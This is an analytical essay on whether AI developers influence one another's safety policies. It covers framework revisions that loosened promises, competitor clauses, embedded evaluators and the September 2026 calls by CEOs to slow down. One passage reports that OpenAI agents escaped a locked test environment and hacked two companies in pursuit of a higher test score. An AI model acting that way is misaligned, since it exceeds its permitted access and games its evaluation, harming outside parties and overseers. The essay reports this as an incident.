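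The first frameworks are hard to attribute to law, because all twelve came before the two main legal requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from later in 2025. Developers that sign it must keep a framework, review it at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and justify any material change within 30 days.

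Since then, outsiders have been able to infer little about peer influence from the mere fact that a developer has a framework. For example, Anthropic issued a separate compliance document in December 2025, and xAI retitled its rules two days before the California law took effect.

### The same kind of document with different contents

The developers' frameworks have different strengths, which suggests that they did not copy one another's rules in detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent.

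Suppose, for example, that there are only two criteria, weighted equally. One company scores 60 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and another does the reverse. Each scores 30 per cent overall, but a composite of the best score on each criterion is 60 per cent. If the second company had copied the first one's framework word for word, both companies and the composite would score 30 per cent, and there would be no gap.

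A composite far above every real company's score therefore suggests that developers have not adopted many of one another's best ideas. Even Anthropic scored 20 points below it. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks up chance differences in scoring.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The composite scored 75 per cent there, while the median developer scored 20 per cent. Eight of the twelve developers scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Governance should be among the easier things to copy, because other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Anthropic had also described its own risk officer in a public document.

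Developers thus seem to have copied the form of a framework more than its content. Some may have mainly wanted to meet a pledge or avoid being the only company without a framework, which Kelman would call compliance. They may also have read one another's rules and disagreed with them.

Nearly all the frameworks shared some weaknesses. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk is acceptable. Developers may share these gaps because they copied each other or because the problems are hard for everyone. A single set of scores cannot show whether frameworks were becoming more alike, which would require scoring successive versions. The scores also measure only developers' written promises, and their conduct may be better or worse.

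### Three-quarters of the changes loosened a promise

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, promise by promise, across twelve revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the promise, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

This figure leaves out 173 new promises. If they are counted as changes, slightly under half of the total were weakenings (230 of 479). However, new promises don't necessarily make up for lost ones. A promise to publish a report, for example, doesn't replace a promise to pause. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a promise in one respect and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the original figure falls to 70 per cent. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. Two other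 Claude models coded a sample and found slightly fewer weakenings than Zhu did, but weakenings were still a large majority.

Developers may all change their safety rules in the same direction without following one another. This is Manski's reflection problem again, and here the changes could have several common causes. The early frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and other developers may have found the same thing independently.

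California law could be another cause. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. But the share of weakenings was 78 per cent before the law took effect and 72 per cent afterwards, so the law is unlikely to be the main reason, unless companies loosened their rules in anticipation.

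In at least one case, legal rules seem to have led a company to weaken a promise. Microsoft had said it would discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the EU code, saying it was aligning its schedule with regulatory obligations.

### Who moved first?

The table lists Zhu's twelve revisions in order. It leaves out several smaller updates by Anthropic and an early one by Google DeepMind, which Zhu did not count.

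| Date | Revised framework | Changes that weakened, removed or moved a promise | New promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | 47 of 57 | 22 |
| February 2025 | xAI, second draft | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | 30 of 32 | 10 |
| August 2025 | xAI | 17 of 27 | 7 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | 17 of 23 | 8 |
| December 2025 | xAI | 1 of 4 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | 9 of 13 | 8 |
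| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 26 |
| April 2026 | Meta 2 | 11 of 24 | 57 |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 11 |
| June 2026 | xAI | 24 of 34 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Naver 2.0 | 11 of 15 | 9 |

Anthropic was the first developer to adopt safety rules and the first to loosen them. It had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in October 2024 it replaced that with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI's large revision came six months later.

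But the company with the oldest rules is also likely to be the first to find them out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta each published their second numbered or dated version between 12 and 16 months after their first. This timing looks more like a review cycle than a reaction to rivals. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not published a second version by September 2026, so they had not followed their rivals in revising their rules.

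Within ten months, four companies each dropped a different number from their safety rules. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in the rate of progress from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using a fourfold increase in effective computing power as a trigger for full testing. In June xAI gave up its rule that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and in July Naver dropped a trigger based on a sixfold gain in performance. The timing suggests that companies may have felt freer to drop a number because rivals had, but it doesn't settle the question, since each may have found its own number unworkable.

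Rivals may also have missed many of these changes. Zhu found that developers' own explanations did not specifically identify 64 per cent of material changes, though about half of those fell within a type of promise that the explanation did mention. The explanations missed 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of improvements. A rival that compared the old and new texts would see every change, but one that read only the announcement would get too favourable a picture.

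### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor clause removes some of the guesswork, because the developer says in advance how rivals could change its behaviour. Such clauses have existed for as long as the frameworks. Karnofsky quotes METR's original proposal, which suggested that a cautious developer might carry on if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. The developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, and it would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe.

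Anthropic's first version had a narrow clause of this kind for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened it in October 2024. Under the new wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

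Six months later OpenAI adopted a similar clause. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
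- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The last condition sets a minimum, but it could be very low. Suppose five developers each block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 40 per cent. If the others had to meet only this condition, each could drop to 41 per cent. The lowest rate would still be 40 per cent, but the average would fall from 80 per cent to about 41.

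The third condition ought to prevent this, but once a careless rival has made a dangerous ability available, each further release seems to add little risk. Several developers could each make that judgement in good faith and together add a lot of risk. OpenAI would also be judging for itself whether its change met the condition, although its duty to announce the change would at least let outsiders object.

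Other developers have tied their rules to rivals in less obvious ways. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's rules let the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's framework originally covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones available. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file with one that omitted the words "match or", without changing the version number. A Meta model that only equalled its rivals' would then have fallen outside the framework, so whether Meta's commitments applied to a model depended on how advanced its competitors' models were.

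This sequence could be imitation, with OpenAI borrowing from Anthropic and Google DeepMind from OpenAI, or several companies could equally have adapted METR's proposal. In either case, Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most elaborate competitor clause is an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The appendix's first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

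| Scenario | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
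| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI's clause allows the company to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. These three promises instead commit Anthropic to more caution when rivals are careful or far behind. None of them requires Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is what people usually mean by a race.

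The second promise is also easy to defeat, because its threshold, in Granovetter's sense, is every relevant competitor, so one careless company can release Anthropic from it. If all developers made only this promise, each could wait for the others to become careful first.

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises weaker ones, and will add to them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might have the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, the new policy leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

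Anthropic has kept all three scenarios in later versions. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called the April change a clarification, and the wording allows it to pause but doesn't require it to.

The July version also affects the scenarios indirectly by revising the threshold for highly capable models. One way to reach it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic explained that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

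### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main argument is about strategic interdependence, meaning that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others go on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic did not argue that its rivals knew better, or that it was embarrassed to be different. It was also not reacting to something a rival had done, since it said this situation "has not yet arisen". A company can therefore respond to what it expects its rivals to do, and comparing dates would not detect this.

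The company had other reasons too. Governments had been slow to regulate, and its old policy seemed to require some safeguards that no single company could provide alone. One example was protection against theft by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky's argument, which he presents as his own view, depends less on what rivals do. He thought the old policy pressured staff to conclude that a model was below a danger threshold, because admitting otherwise could oblige the company to stop work. He also doubted that a unilateral pause would persuade anyone, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. He believed some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

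Critics reply that the promise was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a pause would have been a credible warning. Without the promise, they think, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

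Williams and Freund still viewed the new policy fairly favourably. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would drop when it became inconvenient. That judgement depends on how likely Anthropic ever was to pause. If there was a real chance that it would have, the public lost a meaningful protection.

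### Did rivals use it as an excuse?

Williams and Freund also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But Karnofsky hoped that other companies would make similar changes, including the public risk reports.

Four rivals revised their frameworks in the next five months. Of their 89 changes to existing promises, 52 (58 per cent) weakened them, compared with 75 of 100 in the rivals' earlier revisions. If Anthropic's example had led rivals in general to weaken their promises, the share should have risen. However, the two sets of revisions come from different mixes of companies, and individual companies moved in different directions. Google DeepMind's share fell from 74 per cent in September 2025 to 38 per cent in April 2026, while xAI's rose from 59 per cent across its three earlier revisions to 71 per cent in June.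 OpenAI had not revised its main framework by September.

Meta's revision best fits the worry that developers follow their rivals. Six weeks after Anthropic's change, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the new rule, Meta still cannot deploy such a model externally without strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta also added 57 promises, more than any other developer in a single revision. A rewrite of that size was probably well under way before Anthropic's announcement.

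xAI's revision replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with criteria for accepting "systemic risk", a term from EU law. This wording suggests that xAI may have been responding to EU law rather than following Anthropic's retreat, but xAI did not publish its reasons.

So the early evidence does not support the fear of a general retreat from safety promises. But it covers only four companies over a few months, and only what they put in writing. A rival could leave its written policy unchanged and still be less willing to pause, after seeing that Anthropic could drop a promise to pause and carry on.

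### Outside evaluators and copying upwards

Developers might also copy a rival's caution. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within the company with access similar to an employee's. This access lets them watch a model during training and see how the company makes decisions about it. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for the other developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal.

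On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI took a similar step in November.

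The order of events fits imitation, and normative influence would be a natural explanation, because once one leading developer has let outsiders in, a rival that refuses may seem to have something to hide. But there had been earlier steps in the same direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Apollo Research was also arguing publicly for embedded access in September, and had spent the previous couple of months preparing to provide it. Anthropic had also signed the White House accord that OpenAI later cited, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

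The terms of each arrangement may be better evidence than the dates of whether one company copied another. As Anthropic describes the accord, companies promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean ordinary testing by outsiders. Employee-like access goes further, so if a rival offers that too, the accord alone cannot explain it. Imitation then becomes more likely, although evaluators could also have pressed several companies for the same access.

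A rival could also adopt the term "embedded evaluators" but little of the practice. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the findings of METR's six-person team, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can require redactions of certain sensitive material.

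Gyges thinks the arrangement is no real check, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic answers that evaluators make its conduct easier to verify, and that the company remains responsible for safety. To judge whether another developer has matched even this arrangement, outsiders would need to know what its evaluators can see, what they can publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

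## Was the September 2026 call to slow down a case of peer influence?

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI developers agreed within nine hours that AI development should slow down. Three of them named the fourth in their replies, so peer influence almost certainly affected when they spoke. There is much less evidence that it changed what they believed or how fast their companies worked.

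### Nine hours on a Saturday

The times in the table come from Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Time (US Eastern) | Speaker | Words | What the statement committed the company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" | Admitting outside evaluators |
| About 11:00 | Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Nothing specific |
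| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | Nothing specific |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers without anyone asking them to.

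Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training, so the essay that started the call to slow down set no limit on Anthropic's own speed.

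Altman soon went further than his first post, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said the company could work on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He also suggested that the call might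 be an "election-season psyop".

### What had already happened

Every company except perhaps Musk's was already familiar with the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body to test advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before the events of September.

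On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

In the same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials.

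The AI race already seemed to have eased by August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in releases of leading models to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. There was no formal agreement behind the lull, though the White House was planning to vet new models.

The lull ended in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the days that followed. On the Sunday before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved safety well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On the Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,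 publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best.

The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. The Trump administration disagreed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

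### From words to an accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The one-page accord is voluntary. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its main requests:

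- internal controls that track models' dangerous abilities and can block them from launching cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to manage those controls;
- an external auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the six companies had already adopted several of them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI launched a range of products on the day of the signing that were meant to make AI more capable and independent. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks, who had dared two of the signatories to slow down, praised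 the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

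Anthropic also took steps that directly affect its speed. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh lists other steps, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic can better detect misuse, and the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

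It is hard to tell from these announcements whether AI development has slowed. A model released in October or November is weak evidence, because its developer had probably done most of the training before 12 September. Anthropic's delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, so it could not affect released models before 2027. To detect a change, researchers would have to measure the rate of progress before and after the call on the same scale. OpenAI has proposed a scale based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But even a clear slowdown could have causes other than the call, such as a shortage of computing power.

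### Did the others learn from Amodei?

If the endorsements were an information cascade, we would expect the later speakers to have had no firm view or a different view before the essay, and to have changed their minds because Amodei had spoken.

That doesn't fit Altman or Hassabis. Altman had talked about pacing in July, and the phrase "pace the frontier" echoes the title of a petition his company had helped write. OpenAI also knew more about its agents' escape than Amodei did. Hassabis had published his own plan for testing models two months earlier, so Amodei may have been following him on the need for common standards.

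Musk is a better candidate. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, yet he endorsed this one within an hour. But people in a cascade see only what others chose, whereas Musk could read the essay's 3,800 words of reasons and quoted from them. If the essay changed his mind, it may have done so by argument, a different kind of influence. He may also have read it as evidence from someone with inside knowledge of how fast AI was improving, which would be informational influence without a cascade.

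What the companies did next also suggests they had their own reasons. Within three days OpenAI was backing a bill to require embedded evaluators, and Musk had proposed that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. Musk's proposal was not in Amodei's plan, and someone who was only copying the plan would have had little reason to add it.

### Who would have stood out by keeping quiet?

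If the leaders were afraid of standing apart, each new endorsement should have put more pressure on those who had not spoken, and their statements should have been easy to make and hard to hold them to. The wording fits this explanation well, since the three replies promised nothing specific. The timing partly fits. Hassabis spoke last, when silence from Google DeepMind would have stood out, but Musk spoke after only one rival had, when there was no majority to join.

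Huang's dissent shows that a prominent figure could refuse. Seventeen days later, he sat beside Trump at the White House as a signatory and said the companies were "moving together as one". But his case is weak evidence about the developers, because Nvidia sells them chips and loses business if they all slow down.

The leaders may have worried more about their own staff than about one another. A chief executive who rejected pacing in September would have contradicted senior colleagues who had signed the petition. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. It can end pluralistic ignorance, because employees who privately favour a slowdown discover that others do too.

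Amodei has tried to use this kind of pressure deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became "much more interested" in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It combines fear of a bad reputation with competition for staff, and his only evidence is his own experience.

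Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that such signals can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may claim to care about a practice, and a rival may then overestimate how much recruits value it. For example, ten recruits might mention embedded evaluators when only three chose Anthropic for that reason. Amodei's method could still lead the rival to adopt a useful safeguard, but the rival might drop it after discovering the mistake.

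The companies' later actions do not settle whether they feared standing out. OpenAI's agreement to admit evaluators could be a public gesture or a sincere change of policy. A company that had only complied, in Kelman's sense, would do less where nobody was watching, and that is where outsiders have the least information.

### Were they all reacting to the same events?

A common cause would have pushed the companies towards caution even if they had ignored one another. Many developments in the months before the essay could have had this effect, and the two reasons Amodei gave were both events that affected the whole industry. A common cause would also explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all showed concern before 12 September.

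On Friday 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. Fortune published the interview on Saturday, the same day that Amodei's essay and the endorsements came out. Unless Altman already knew about the essay, his decision cannot have been a response to it.

Amodei's essay must have prompted the timing of the other three leaders' statements, since all three named him and shared events cannot explain why the statements came so close together. If each of the three would have made such a statement anyway, on a random day in the next 50, the chance that all of them would have spoken on the same day as Amodei is one in 125,000. The simplest account is that events over the summer had brought most of the leaders close to this position, and the essay gave them an occasion to say so.

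The OpenAI breach happened at one of the companies, so it was also not an outside event in the usual sense. Anthropic was reacting to a competitor's accident. In Manski's terms, though, this is not a response to a competitor's choice, because OpenAI did not choose to have its agents escape. If another developer's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Amodei could have written much the same essay.

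### Were they waiting for one another?

A company may find slowing down worthwhile only if its rivals slow down too. If so, we would expect its leaders to call for joint action, promise little on their own and ask the government to bind everyone. This explanation fits the wording of the statements better than any other. The staff who signed the petition blamed "intense competitive pressure" for each company's reluctance to slow down alone, and Amodei asked for limits on progress that would cover all the leading developers. Musk's and Altman's quick replies also fit, because a leader who publicly endorses a slowdown shows rivals that he might be willing to join one.

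A company's refusal to meet Sacks's challenge and slow down alone would be weak evidence that its leaders were insincere, but accepting would be stronger evidence that they meant it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere. A sincere company that fears being overtaken might refuse to slow down alone 80 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 95 per cent of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance that the company is insincere only to about 54 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8)). If the company did slow down alone, that chance would fall to 20 per cent (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2)). Sacks was therefore wrong that a refusal would expose the call as a trick, but a company that met his challenge would deserve some credit.

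Anthropic partly met it. Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic took this step although no rival had promised to match it, which doesn't fit the strict version of this reading.

A weaker version is still possible, in which a company slows down a little on its own and much more if its rivals must do the same. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

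Companies may also lose less by holding back than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. Investors may have been responding to something else, but if a company gains from announcing a delay, the announcement is weaker evidence that it is sincere.

### Were they trying to avoid tougher rules?

Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's "only route to avoid a crackdown that's not on its terms". If that was the motive, we would expect the companies to have spoken when legislation seemed likely, offered voluntary measures and resisted binding ones.

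The timing fits this explanation, with Congress under pressure and an election approaching. So does the accord, which left the companies to police themselves. There is also evidence that lobbying has not matched public statements. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds a commercial motive. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. That gives Anthropic a reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't explain why competitors that were behind agreed.

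The companies' support for legislation is harder to explain if they were simply trying to prevent it. In his first essay, Amodei asked governments to require what Anthropic was doing voluntarily, and OpenAI backed a federal bill on embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed letting the government or licensed testers block dangerous models before release and during training. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. However, a company can support one law to prevent a harsher one, and even Amodei's proposals are mild compared with Sanders's ban.

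Sacks's "election-season" theory predicts that the calls should have stopped after the vote on 3 November. Amodei published his second essay almost four weeks after the vote, and he asked for more than he had in the first. But the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, and demands for new restrictions were growing, so the companies still had a political reason to look responsible. A better test will come if Congress moves towards a binding law and the companies have to decide whether to lobby for it, against it or for a weaker version.

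### What outsiders cannot see

The leaders may have talked before they made their statements, but the public record starts with the statements themselves. Three of their companies were already discussing a standards body, and Musk endorsed a long essay within an hour. No public evidence establishes that Amodei showed the others a draft, but if he did, we could infer almost nothing about who influenced whom from the order in which they spoke.

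Outsiders also cannot tell what would have happened without the essay. Altman might have made the same statement a week later, or the leaders might each have waited for another to go first. Surveying or interviewing the leaders might help, but they have reasons to present their decisions as principled.

The largest gap in the evidence is the companies' private schedules. Anthropic announced its delay, but its stated reasons don't establish whether it would have delayed anyway. OpenAI, Google or xAI could have postponed a training run without announcing it, or endorsed pacing without changing their plans. Dated internal plans from the weeks around 12 September could show whether any company changed its schedule after Amodei's essay. Internal records sometimes become public. In September, The New York Times used OpenAI emails to report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security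 months before the Hugging Face breach.

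## Where does the comparison between people and AI companies fail?

Even if every company's internal plans became public, explaining them would take a theory of how companies respond to one another. The best-tested theories of influence describe individuals, and it is tempting to apply them to companies by analogy:

1. People tend to follow others when they are unsure of the answer, a mistake would matter and they can see what others choose.
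2. AI developers are unsure how much caution is enough, a mistake could be catastrophic and they can see what their rivals do.
3. Companies respond to these conditions as people do.
4. Therefore AI developers tend to follow one another.

The argument depends most on the claim that higher stakes make people conform more on hard tasks, but this is also where the evidence about people is weakest. It comes mainly from Baron and colleagues' eyewitness experiments. On easy tasks, higher stakes reduced conformity.

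The claim about developers is only partly true. They do face real uncertainty, because nobody knows how much testing a new kind of model needs. But much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company, and developers know far more about what their rivals say than about their rivals' tests.

The largest problem with comparing people to companies is that an AI developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do, even if it is certain of the facts and indifferent to everyone's opinion. Rivals can make caution less profitable by taking the developer's customers while it waits. In Asch's experiments, the other students' answers could embarrass a participant, but they could not change the correct answer or what he would gain from giving it.

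### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The table shows what either company earns, given its own choice and the other's.

| This company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will be careful, it expects to earn 2.4 by being careful (0.6 × 4) and 2.6 by being fast (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2). It therefore goes fast, although it would prefer both companies to be careful. At 70 per cent, it expects 2.8 from being careful and 2.7 from being fast, so it chooses to be careful. The two choices are equally good when the chance is two thirds.

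Suppose the rival's chief executive publicly promises to be careful, and the company raises its estimate of the chance that the rival will be careful from 60 to 70 per cent. The company then becomes careful too. To an observer this would look like conformity, much as the statements of September 2026 did. But the company changed its behaviour only because it changed its mind about what its rival will do. It has no wish for approval and has learned nothing new about the danger of its models.

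The same promise would achieve nothing if a company earned 5 by being the only fast one. Each company would earn more by being fast whether its rival was careful (5 rather than 4) or fast (2 rather than 0). Both would go fast and earn 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would earn if both were careful.

Game theorists call the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with 3 a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that each state would do better to cooperate if the other did. Whether the same is true of companies depends on how much each expects to gain from being the only one to go fast, which outsiders can't easily measure.

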